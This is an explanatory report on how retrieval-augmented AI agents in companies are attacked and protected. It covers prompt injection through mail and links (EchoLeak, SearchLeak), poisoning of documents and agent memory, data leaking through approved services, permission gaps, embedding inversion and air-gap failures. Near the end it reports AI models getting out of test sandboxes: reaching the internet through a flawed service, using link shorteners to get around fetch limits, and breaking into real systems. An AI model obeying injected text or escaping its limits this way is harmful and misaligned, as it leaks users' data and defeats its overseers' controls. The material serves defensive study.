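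Injection is hard to block because the model receives commands and evidence as one stream of text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of the Copilot flaw, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects data. Programmers can guard against SQL injection by enforcing a strict format for the data, but ordinary language has no such format.

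Ordinary business mail makes the problem worse because it also contains instructions. An agent should act on "Please disregard our May quotation and use the attached prices" if the message comes from the right supplier. Whether the instruction is legitimate depends on who sent it and what that person has the authority to decide, and the agent can't determine either from the words alone.

### How few passages it takes

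Poisoning has to clear two hurdles, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, explain. The retriever must return the planted text, and the text must then mislead the model. The chance of success is the product of the two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

This formula does not include the planted share of the corpus. Suppose the parts maker's index holds a million passages and the retriever returns the five that best match a question. Five planted passages are only 0.0005 per cent of the corpus, but if they are the five best matches, they are the only passages the model receives, and the 999,995 genuine ones have no influence on the answer.

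*PoisonedRAG* (2024), the first study to demonstrate such an attack, used similar numbers. The attacker planted five texts per target question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 per cent of those questions. The attacker could add documents but could not inspect the retriever or the model.

This result is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, points out that when planted texts can fill all the retrieved places, nothing contradicts them, so the test shows only that a model follows its documents. The simple pipeline in such tests also lacks steps that many companies now use. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the attack on a system that splits documents into short passages and re-ranks the search results. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell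 from 88 to 13 per cent, because splitting had broken up the planted text and the ranking model gave higher places to passages that answered the question on their own.

Nie and colleagues then designed an attack with those two steps in mind, and it succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Changing the length of the passages or the way software splits them never brought the rate below 70 per cent. The attacker could add or alter a few documents and practise on similar open-source models, but had no access to the target's own models. An outsider could meet those conditions, because anyone can download open-source models. The 13 per cent figure therefore measures protection only against an attacker who hasn't adapted.

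Their generous definition of success counts any answer that matches the attacker's, apparently even if the correct answer appears beside it. In the simple pipeline, the attack's success rate and the system's accuracy add up to 121 per cent, which suggests that at least a fifth of the answers contained both. A buyer who read such an answer would at least see that something was wrong.

### Whether an agent is harder to fool

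An attacker needs to plant several documents to fill every place in the retrieved results, and *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of single-passage attacks, treats an attacker who can plant five as a stronger opponent. Korn therefore planted one passage per question and compared four systems, all built on GPT-5-mini. He tested them on 921 factual questions with a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages.

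The simplest system searched once and read ten passages. The agentic system could search again and open individual documents. In the third, ten agents each read one passage and then debated the answer. The fourth, a recursive language model, wrote small programs to sift through about 2,600 passages on the topic and called itself on parts of them.

Korn's attacker could write to the collection and knew each question and its correct answer, but did not know which system would read the planted passage. Some planted passages only stated a wrong answer. Others were written to rank highly in the search and to cast doubt on the sources that had the right answer. The last two columns of the table count a question only if the system answered it correctly without a planted passage and retrieved the passage when one was planted.

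| System | Correct with nothing planted | Fooled by a plain false passage | Fooled by a crafted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate among ten agents | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

In the first row, the single-search system retrieved the plain passages for about 61.5 per cent of questions, so by the formula above their overall success rate was about 30 per cent (0.615 × 0.493). It retrieved the crafted passages almost every time, and their overall rate was about 82 per cent. If it had also retrieved every plain passage, they would have succeeded 49 per cent of the time. Better retrieval therefore accounts for roughly 19 points of the difference, and more persuasive wording for the other 33. Korn concludes that defences should concentrate on how the model weighs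 evidence.

Agentic RAG did much better than a single search, probably because the agent could look for other passages on the same point and go with the majority. The recursive model did better still, but Korn cannot say how much of the improvement came from its method rather than the number of genuine passages it read. The debate did poorly even with nothing planted, giving no definite answer to 41.4 per cent of questions. This may be partly because Korn's version differed from the original design.

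A company shouldn't expect the same protection for its private records. Korn kept only questions for which the ordinary search found a correct passage, and Wikipedia often states a fact in several places. GPT-5-mini may also have known many of the answers already. The parts maker's titanium contract may be the only source for its own terms, so if somebody plants a forged amendment, an agent that searches again may find only the contract to contradict it. Genuine amendments also declare earlier figures out of date, so the agent can't treat such a statement as a sign of forgery. Korn's attacker had not adapted to the agentic system, and adapting made a large difference in Nie and colleagues' tests.

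The systems seldom warned the reader either. At most 14.9 per cent of the agentic system's responses to the crafted passages gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction. The true figure is probably about half that, because the model that sorted the responses was right about this category only about half the time.

### Planted memories

A planted document can do harm for longer if the agent keeps notes between sessions. Suppose a supplier falsely claims in an email that a rival has stopped making a certain bearing, and the agent notes this down. Months later, the agent may leave the rival out of a comparison, even if somebody has since deleted the email. If the agent didn't record the source, the mistake will be hard to trace.

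The 2026 survey of agent security describes AgentPoison, an attack on both an agent's memory and its document collection. It succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with less than 0.1 per cent of the records poisoned, which would be fewer than five notes in a memory of 5,000. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two more attacks of this kind, MINJA and MemoryGraft, and explains that the planted records affect what an agent later retrieves, plans and does.

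According to Tran and colleagues, AgentPoison assumes an attacker who can inspect both the retriever and the model, and its planted records are retrieved only when a question contains a chosen trigger. *DenialRAG* treats the ability to get a trigger into someone else's question as separate from the ability to plant a document. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a stranger with the purchasing department's email address could do. The assumption of access to the model is more realistic when an isolated company runs an open-weight model, because an attacker who finds out which model it uses can download and study a copy.

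### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

In EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described earlier, an outside email led Copilot to put internal data in a web address. The attacker needed only to email an employee and had no access to Copilot itself. Reddy and Gujral explain that the address pointed to an image in Copilot's answer, which loaded automatically on the employee's screen, so nobody had to click on anything. The request went to a Microsoft Teams service on the list of approved destinations, which forwarded it to an outside server.

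The email's text also led Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. This undermines one of the main benefits of grounding, because readers can't check a source that the answer doesn't name. A log kept by the retrieval software, which doesn't depend on the model, would still show that the email was in the prompt.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a production system. But it was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

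A year later, the security firm Varonis found another leak in the same product. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), the firm's own account, describes an attack that began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The link carried an instruction, which Copilot followed as if the employee had typed it. Copilot searched the employee's mail, calendar and files, and put the results in the address of an image. The browser requested the image through an approved destination, this time Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which fetched the outside address. Microsoft had a safeguard to make such images harmless, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer, when the browser had already sent the request.

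This attack only partly resembled EchoLeak. The instruction came from a link, not a retrieved document, so screening the corpus would not have stopped it. But data could leave in almost the same way, through an approved service that would contact an outside address on request. Taler advises companies to treat every such service as a possible route for data theft. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft has since fixed it, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) mentions no reports of active exploitation.

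### What an air gap would have stopped

Both leaks ended with a request to a server on the internet, which an air gap would have blocked. A private network with a list of approved destinations might not have blocked it, because in both cases the data left through a destination on the list.

The hostile email would have reached the agent even behind an air gap, because somebody has to carry suppliers' messages across and a virus scanner would not stop a plain sentence. That sentence could then sway the agent's recommendations, or lead it to copy confidential details into the remarks field of a purchase order, which has to go to the supplier anyway.

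Poisoning works just as well behind an air gap, because no data has to leave the building. The false load rating causes harm when a buyer believes it and orders the bearings, and a false note in the agent's memory can cause harm in the same way. An employee with a grudge who edits the wiki is already inside the boundary.

### Vetting, screening and comparing documents

The company can control what enters its corpus, unlike the operator of a web search tool. The parts maker could keep signed contracts in a separate collection that only the contracts office can add to, and have the agent search only there when a buyer asks about contract terms. The agent would then not take a cancellation fee from a stranger's email, though a dishonest member of the contracts office could still plant a false one.

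Researchers have paid little attention to protecting the document collection. Xu and colleagues sorted 135 studies published up to April 2026 and found that 42 of the 64 studies on attacks concerned planting material before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 on defences focused mainly on protecting the collection. The rest covered defences that act during or after retrieval, or that control access to confidential material.

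Many of these later defences screen passages for signs of tampering. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is based on the observation that planted texts tend to be dense with words related to both the question and the attacker's answer, while genuine texts range more widely. This may hold for encyclopedia articles, but a genuine contract clause is also short and direct, so the filter could easily flag it. Xu and colleagues also warn that newer planted texts are fluent and fit in with the documents around them, which leaves a filter little to detect.

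Other methods compare the retrieved passages with one another or with what the model learned in training. Nie and colleagues tested four of these methods against their adapted attack. With GPT-4o on one set of questions, the best method cut the attack's success rate from 92 to 69 per cent. Across four models and three sets of questions, between 65 and 86 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Methods that rely on what the model learned in training would probably do worse at the parts maker, because the model wasn't trained on the company's contracts.

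Reddy and Gujral suggest the simpler measure of labeling text that came from outside and instructing the model to give it no authority. The same label can appear beside the citation, so a buyer can see that a load rating comes from the firm selling the bearing. But nothing guarantees that the model will follow the instruction. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some settings. Such a restriction is a firmer barrier than a label, but a purchasing agent that couldn't use suppliers' emails would be of little use.

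### How often injection still succeeds

Developers also train models to resist injected instructions, and they publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from OpenAI's August 2026 update. When an automated attacker posed as the user, the GPT-5.6 Sol model failed about 0.05 per cent of the time. The more relevant test for a company that relies on retrieval placed the instructions in emails, web pages, files or other material that the model received through a tool. Those attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 per cent of the time against two related models.

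How often injection attacks succeed against Anthropic's models depends heavily on the setting and on the safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports from the May 2026 system card that 31.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded with safeguards off, and 0.5 per cent with them on. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 2.09 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41 per cent against the newer Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark for injection through documents and tools.

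Models are clearly improving, but the companies use different tests, so nobody can rank them by these numbers. TechRepublic also cautions that OpenAI's rates count successful attempts in a test and do not give the probability of a breach at a real company. An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

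1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email had a 3.77 per cent chance of succeeding, twenty emails would give an attacker about a 54 per cent chance of at least one success. At 0.5 per cent, the attacker would need about 140 emails for even odds. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Twenty copies of an email that failed once would probably all fail, while an attacker who can see what the agent does with each message could improve the next one. The purchasing department might notice 140 strange emails from one sender, but not if they looked like ordinary quotations.

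A company that isolates its agent can't assume it will get these low rates. The fall from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent came from safeguards that Anthropic added around the model. If the parts maker ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have to install, test and update similar safeguards.

### Keeping hostile text away from the tools

No published injection success rate is zero in every setting, so a safer design assumes that some injections will succeed and limits the tools and data they can reach. At the parts maker, a model with no tools and no access to the price files could read each supplier's email and fill in a form with the part number, price and delivery date. Software would check that the part exists and that the price is a number. The agent that drafts purchase orders would see only the form, which has no field that could hold an instruction.

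Some useful information doesn't fit in the fields either. A supplier may write that a price holds only for orders placed by Friday, and a free-text field for such remarks would let instructions through again. The company could add a field for the expiry date, but it can't foresee every condition a supplier might set, so a buyer would still have to read the unusual emails.

The form also doesn't stop a false price, which is still a valid number. The software would have to compare the price with the contract to catch a false one.

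## Does retrieval respect who is allowed to see what?

A document can be genuine, current and free of hidden instructions and still reach someone who isn't allowed to read it. At the parts maker, a junior buyer can read signed contracts and price lists, but not the notes for the company's next negotiation. If the buyer asks the agent what titanium is likely to cost next year, those notes may well match the question better than any contract. An ordinary search will then return the notes, because it compares the question with the passages without checking who is asking.

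Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this mismatch the relevance-authorization gap. They work at the software company Red Hat, and they write the condition for a secure search as:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the collection, q is the question, u is the user, and θ is the lowest relevance score that counts as a match. P is the access policy, which gives "permit" or "deny" for each pair of user and document. Ordinary retrieval applies only the first half of the condition, which does not involve the user, so better ranking cannot enforce the access policy.

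The researchers tested this with three invented tenants, which are groups that share a system but should not see each other's data. The tenants were finance, engineering and legal departments with 100 documents each. In 300 trials, a member of one department asked for another department's documents. Without a permission check, 98 to 100 per cent of the requests returned at least one passage the user had no right to see, but none did with the check.

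The first figure is unsurprising, since every request targeted forbidden documents and nothing blocked it. It doesn't show how often everyday questions would cause leaks. The second is more informative, especially because the check also withstood 90 requests containing injected instructions, some of which were written to look as if they came from somebody with more authority. The check relies on the user's verified identity, so the wording of the question doesn't affect the result.

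### Filtering before or after the ranking

Suppose seven of the ten passages that best match the titanium question come from files the junior buyer isn't allowed to open. The company can remove those seven after the search, have the database apply permissions during the search, or keep restricted files in a separate collection that the buyer's searches don't include.

| Where the check happens | What the model receives | What can still leak |
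|---|---|---|
| After ranking | The three permitted passages among the best ten | Forbidden text, if the filter fails or a log records the unfiltered results; the existence of hidden matches |
| Before ranking | The ten best permitted passages | Text with the wrong access label; faint traces in response times or word statistics |
| Separate collections | The ten best passages from the collections the buyer may open | Text that somebody filed in the wrong collection |

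Filtering after ranking harms the answer as well as security. Three passages may not contain enough to answer the question, which makes the model more likely to guess. The software could fetch more passages, but to be left with ten it would have to fetch about 33 if the buyer may see 30 per cent of the close matches, and about 1,000 if the buyer may see 1 per cent. In one of the Red Hat tests, the software fetched five times as many passages as it needed. It found every relevant passage in a collection of 100, but only 10 per cent of them in a collection of 1,000 and 0.2 per cent in one of 50,000. The test data was artificial, and a company whose departments write about different subjects would probably miss fewer relevant passages.

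The gap in the results can also reveal that documents are being withheld. If every other metal brings up ten passages and titanium brings up three, the buyer can guess that the company is keeping something about titanium from junior staff. The buyer might then work out which supplier it concerns by repeating the question with different suppliers' names. Filtering before ranking mostly avoids this, but keyword search often weights words by their rarity in the whole collection, so documents the buyer can't see may still shift the scores slightly.

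Published leak rates vary widely for systems that retrieve text first and filter it afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a test in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of basic queries. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) found leaks in only 0.2 per cent of 1,000 queries, and none when the database did the filtering. The first figure probably counts any unauthorised text that left the database, and the second only text that got past the filter. The second figure also depends on which filter bugs Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate.

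A company can combine the methods. The running example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) filters by access labels during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate collection. The parts maker could do the same, keeping the negotiation notes in the separate collection. Giving every group its own collection would separate the documents most strongly, but each collection adds storage and upkeep.

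### Who does the checking

The Red Hat design has three layers. When a document enters the system, software labels every passage with its owner. When someone searches, the system first checks whether that person may use the collection, then checks each passage. All tenants share one language model, but this doesn't expose restricted passages because only permitted ones reach the prompt.

These checks run on the server rather than in the application on the user's computer. Checks in either place prevented every leak in the tests, but someone who tampers with the application could skip its check and call the unfiltered search directly. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Running the agent's whole loop on the server added about three seconds to an answer, mostly because of how the system handled tool calls.

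The guarantee holds only if the login system identifies the user correctly, the ownership labels are right, and the database applies the filters it receives. It does not cover an insider who runs the machines.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that a separate gate that never reads the user's request, rather than a language model, should decide who may see what. A company might prefer a model because it can interpret a vague policy, but the evidence so far supports a separate gate. Liu and colleagues describe an AI filter that inferred access from users' roles and scored 0.89 on F1 (a measure combining missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1), while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, designed to recognise confidential requests, caught only 74.35 per cent of them when users left out the project's name.

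Users may be allowed to see only part of the information they ask for. A buyer might ask how the company's titanium costs compare with its profit on the finished parts, but have access only to the costs. The agent could refuse, answer the permitted half and explain what is missing, or ask the buyer to narrow the question. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) adds that the agent must check permissions before asking for any clarification. Asking "Do you mean the Hartmann contract or the Hartmann acquisition?" would reveal the acquisition to someone who isn't allowed to know about it. A system that follows links between records has to check permission at each link, as Xu and colleagues note, because a permitted contract can lead to a forbidden file.

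### Agents with more access than their users

Permission checks fail if the system checks the wrong identity. An agent often logs in to the company's systems with its own account, which needs broad access because the agent serves everybody. When the junior buyer asks for a customer's drawing, the drawing store receives the request from the agent's account, which is allowed to open every drawing, and returns it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program that holds authority on behalf of many people uses it for someone who lacks it, even if nobody intends harm. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) reports that current agents typically get either full access to a service or none, so an agent that only needs to add a meeting to a calendar can also read and change every other meeting.

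The agent could check each user's rights before it acts. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested how well current models do this on 100 office tasks. Each task had two versions, nearly always with the same request, but the company's records made it permissible in only one. An agent passed a task only if it completed the permitted version and did no harm in the forbidden one, so it could not score well by always refusing or always complying. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8 per cent of the tasks.

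In the forbidden versions, 78.3 per cent of violations were premature reads, in which the agent opened a record before confirming that it was allowed to. In one example, an agent must confirm that a new payee has passed verification before it opens the payee's bank details. If it fetches the payment policy and the bank details together, it may find that verification failed and correctly refuse to pay, but it has already read a record it had no right to open. Two configurations of Google's Gemini 4 made this mistake in about a third of the forbidden versions. Two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 rarely did, but they refused between 31.8 and 45.2 per cent of legitimate requests.

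Telling the agents which checks to make raised four models' pass rates on 12 tasks with restricted records from between 30.6 and 86.1 per cent to between 97.2 and 100 per cent. The models could evidently apply the rules, but without the instruction they often failed to look for them first. However, a company that can list the checks in advance can usually enforce them with ordinary software, which is more dependable than an instruction. The company can also have the agent act with the user's own permissions, or with credentials limited to the task.

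### Permissions lost along the way

The user's identity can also be lost when several agents share the work. Suppose the buyer's agent passes the titanium question to a second agent that specialises in contracts. If the request doesn't carry the buyer's identity, the second agent can check only whether the first agent has access. Its answer may then go into shared notes, where an agent working for somebody else will find it with no sign that it came from a restricted file. Preventing this requires every request to carry the original user's identity and every note to keep the restrictions of its sources. Arceo and Narsing warn of a similar problem within a single conversation, because text retrieved under earlier permissions stays in the agent's memory unless the system rechecks it at each turn.

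These faults are easy to miss because each check can work correctly. *Context Kubernetes* (2026), which describes a system for delivering company documents to agents, reports that its prototype sent human-resources policy to sales agents in most queries because one field was omitted. Every permission check passed, so only a test of what the agents received would have exposed the fault.

Data can leak between tenants through parts of the system other than the model. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026), no question put to one tenant's model extracted another tenant's data. But when the researchers attacked the database credentials and shared logs, the defences stopped 92 per cent of 55 attempts. A log that records every prompt in full also contains every retrieved passage, and it may have much looser permissions than the files the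 passages came from.

Users can also pool what they learn. Some services add random noise to the search so that no account can reliably tell whether a particular document is in the index. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) shows that when k accounts of the same tenant combine their results, leakage grows roughly with √k. Sixteen accounts together could therefore learn about four times as much as the limit for one account suggests.

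### Loose permissions and ignored labels

Even a perfect check only enforces the permissions the company has set, which are often too broad. Somebody at the parts maker may have shared a folder of customers' drawings with the whole company years ago, with little harm because few people knew where it was. Once the agent indexes the folder, any employee who asks about a similar part may get its contents. The check allows this because P(u, d) equals "permit".

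This is called oversharing, and Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that their access system can't detect it, because the system assumes that whoever granted the permissions did so correctly. The parts maker would have to review its folders before indexing them, starting with those open to everyone. Microsoft offers a stopgap called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole sites from Copilot without changing their permissions.

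Software can also ignore a correct label. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in companies that had set a rule to keep such emails away from it. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

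ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The user had written the emails, so Copilot was not showing one employee's mail to another. But the companies had set the rule to keep this text out of the AI system, and for at least some time it did not work. Office365ITPros says that Sent Items is an obvious place to test such a rule. A customer could also have tested it by sending an email with a confidential label and an invented project name, then asking Copilot about the project.

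### Copies that outlive the original

The index holds copies of the company's documents, and a change to an original doesn't automatically reach them. If the parts maker restricts a contract after a dispute begins, the software must update the label on every passage from that contract. Until it does, the agent keeps quoting the contract to people who can no longer open it. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's record and updating its embedding, but the record and embedding were on the same test database. If a company copies permissions into its index once a night, the delay could be almost a day. Storing documents, permissions and embeddings in one database and changing them in a single step removes the delay.

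Deletion can be just as incomplete. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file on disk, because the database had only marked them as deleted. Anyone who could read the file, or an old backup of it, could extract them.

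The researchers then tried to reconstruct the text. From 98 deleted records about living people, they recovered 25.5 per cent of the personal names and 46.4 per cent of the places. Some of these could have been guesses based on what such texts usually contain, so they also tested 50 deleted records that mentioned people or places found nowhere in the remaining data. They recovered such details from nine of these records. On real intensive-care notes, the method recovered almost nothing.

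The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when somebody deletes the record. This reduced recovery to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. It works only if the key is erased, and they found that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on the disk too.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Live embeddings carry the same risk, though some organisations store them believing that nobody can turn them back into text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained models to reconstruct text from the embeddings of three embedding models. The table shows how often the reconstructed text matched the original word for word, ignoring capitalisation, across 800 texts of each kind.

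| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% |

These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence. The passages in a company's index are usually much longer, so exact recovery would probably be rarer. The health-related instructions were also repetitive, which may have made them easier to guess. But Elaasar and Lopes tried only one method, and a stronger one might recover more.

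Stolen embeddings can reveal what a document is about even if the thief can't recover every word. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) reconstructed the openings of real emails from the energy company Enron, using a method that needs no separate training for each embedding model. Each took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. The results were garbled, but an email congratulating a colleague on a promotion still came out as one about a promotion, with the correct new job title. For each of the four embedding models they tested, more than 80 per cent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. That is a low standard, and GPT-4 judged whether it was met. But a competitor would still find it useful to learn only which supplier and which metal a memo concerned. Zhang and colleagues advise companies to treat leaked embeddings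 as leaked documents.

The methods compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) all require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. An isolated company probably uses an embedding model that anyone can download, which would make the first requirement easy to meet. The thief also needs the stored embeddings, so the index files and backups need the same protection as the contracts. Many vector databases store the original passage next to its embedding, so a thief who copies one of these can read the text without reconstructing it.

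### Secrets assembled from permitted documents

Some secrets can be inferred by combining documents that a user is allowed to see. The junior buyer may be allowed to see delivery schedules, the quality department's travel calendar and the list of firms applying to become suppliers. Together these could show that the company is about to replace its titanium supplier, even though the decision itself is in a file the buyer can't open. An employee could always have worked this out, but an agent can run twenty searches in a few minutes and summarise the results. In a simpler case from Sharma and Grossman, an agent that may read only this week's calendar can still infer next week's meetings from entries marked "weekly".

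The access policy can't prevent this, because P(u, d) applies to one document at a time. It is also difficult to catch by checking the finished answer. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any wording copied from protected documents. It reduced the copying of long passages to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from one model. The filter missed these facts because it compared phrases, and the model could state the same fact in different words.

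### The same failures behind an air gap

An air gap would change none of these results. The junior buyer, the agent and the negotiation notes are all inside the boundary, so the notes can reach the buyer without any data crossing it. Staff can still open an overshared folder, and the agent's account has the same broad access.

Isolation makes it harder to take a stolen index out of the building, and the cloud provider's staff can no longer read the index. Instead, the company's own administrators have access to the index files, logs and backups. The Red Hat design's guarantee excludes these insiders.

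Faults in the permission software may also last longer in an air-gapped system. Microsoft corrected the Copilot fault with a configuration update sent to customers worldwide. An air-gapped system with the same fault would go on summarising confidential emails until somebody carried the correction in and installed it.

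## How isolated are "air-gapped" AI systems in practice?

A company can pay for an air-gapped AI system and get one that still connects to outside networks. An agent relies on many services besides the model, and the developers of those services mostly assume that a machine can reach the internet. If one connection stays open, the system is on a private network rather than air-gapped, but the company will still trust it with files it would never have put on a private network.

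### What has to run inside the boundary

Suppose the parts maker wants to run its purchasing agent on machines with no outside connection. To have a model that can answer prompts, the company needs the model's weights (the files that hold its parameters) and inference servers (the machines that run it). But the agent also has to search files, recognise users and run tools, and an ordinary installation often relies on outside services for these jobs.

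| Part | What it does for the purchasing agent | What it often connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and inference servers | Write the answers and choose the tools | A provider's hosted model |
| Embedding model and document index | Find passages in contracts and emails | A hosted embedding service |
| Identity service | Confirms who the buyer is, so that permission checks work | A cloud login service |
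| Package mirror | Keeps local copies of the software libraries that the tools use | Public software registries |
| Logs and monitoring | Record what the agent retrieved and did | The vendor's dashboard |
| Licences | Confirm that the company may run the software | The vendor's licence server |
| Certificates and clocks | Let the servers recognise one another and agree on the time | Public certificate authorities and time servers |

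If the company overlooks one of these parts, somebody will later have a good reason to open a connection. For example, if nobody arranges an offline licence, the software may stop when its licence expires. An engineer with forty buyers waiting may then open the firewall to the vendor's licence server, planning to close it after an hour, and then forget.

A complete system has more components than the table shows. Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services in its air-gapped product that fall under a provisional authorisation from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. Besides the Gemini models, they include document search, embedding models, databases, access control, encryption keys, a certificate authority, a software registry, backup, intrusion detection, audit logs and billing reports.

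### What the vendors offer

Google sells both a "connected" and an "air-gapped" version of Distributed Cloud, its cloud equipment for customers' own premises. The air-gapped version has a local control plane, the software that administrators use to configure and run everything else. Google says this version never needs a connection to Google Cloud, and its datasheet describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Customers must buy the hardware and software together, and can run the system themselves or have an approved partner host it.

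A system that can run without an outside connection may still have one. Google's list of services also includes virtual private networks, dedicated links to other networks, and egress gateways, which let internal machines connect to addresses outside their own network. Google doesn't specify where these connections lead, and they may reach only the customer's other internal networks. But an administrator could connect any of them to a network that has internet access.

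Google also offers a short "hosted" trial, in which customers sign in remotely to a system already running elsewhere. If the parts maker loaded its real contracts into this trial to test the product's isolation, it would be sending them outside its own boundary.

Microsoft's offering covers a wider range of connections. In February 2026, Phillips announced in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* that Azure Local, which runs cloud services on a customer's premises, could now operate with no cloud connection. Versions of Microsoft's mail and document servers can run the same way, which matters for an agent that has to search mail and documents. Foundry Local runs the AI models, but Microsoft offers the large ones only to "qualified customers".

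In the connected mode, the control plane stays in Microsoft's cloud, so the commands that manage the model and the contracts come from outside even if both are in the customer's building. In the disconnected mode, the control plane runs on the premises too. Microsoft also supports sites that connect intermittently. Such a site is not air-gapped while connected, and anything the agent has left in an outgoing queue since the last connection could leave then.

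Phillips promises customers support with updates and "operational health", but doesn't explain how updates would reach a disconnected site or how Microsoft would learn about the site's health. A buyer should ask, since the data might travel on a disk carried by courier or over a temporary network link.

### Ways out that nobody intended

Isolation can fail even if nobody attacks it. The simplest failure is a forgotten network route. A technician may have connected a server to the office network to download drivers during installation, or an administrator may have added a firewall rule for a data transfer that finished last year. The system works normally with the route still open, so nobody has a reason to check for it.

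Name lookups are easier to miss. Before a machine connects to a named server, it requests the server's address from a name server. If the company's name server doesn't have the address, it usually forwards the request to one outside the network. The firewall may block the connection that follows, but the request, including whatever text was in the name, has already left the network. An isolated network therefore needs a name server that resolves only the names of internal machines and refuses all other requests.

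Software may also send telemetry, meaning usage statistics and crash reports, to the company that made it. A crash report from the retrieval software could contain the passage it was processing when it failed, such as a page of titanium prices. Administrators usually have to switch telemetry off separately in each component, and an update may switch it back on. A remote support link carries a similar risk. If the parts maker opens one so that a vendor's engineer can repair the index, the link stays open through the boundary until somebody closes it.

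A permitted service that can itself reach outside is the hardest of these to judge. Some package mirrors, for example, fetch a missing library from the internet when a machine requests it. The agent's machine has no internet connection of its own, but it can send requests to a machine that does. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both relied on a permitted service that could reach outside.

In July, OpenAI (2026) described a test environment in which the only permitted service had a previously unknown flaw. Models reached the internet through that service and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a milder example, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases of this kind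 that it identified.

### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests, and the results are the best-documented example of isolation that failed through misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, across three incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

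The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access. But the security firm Irregular had set up the machines, and they did have internet access, which neither company knew. The models didn't have to get past any barrier to reach the internet.

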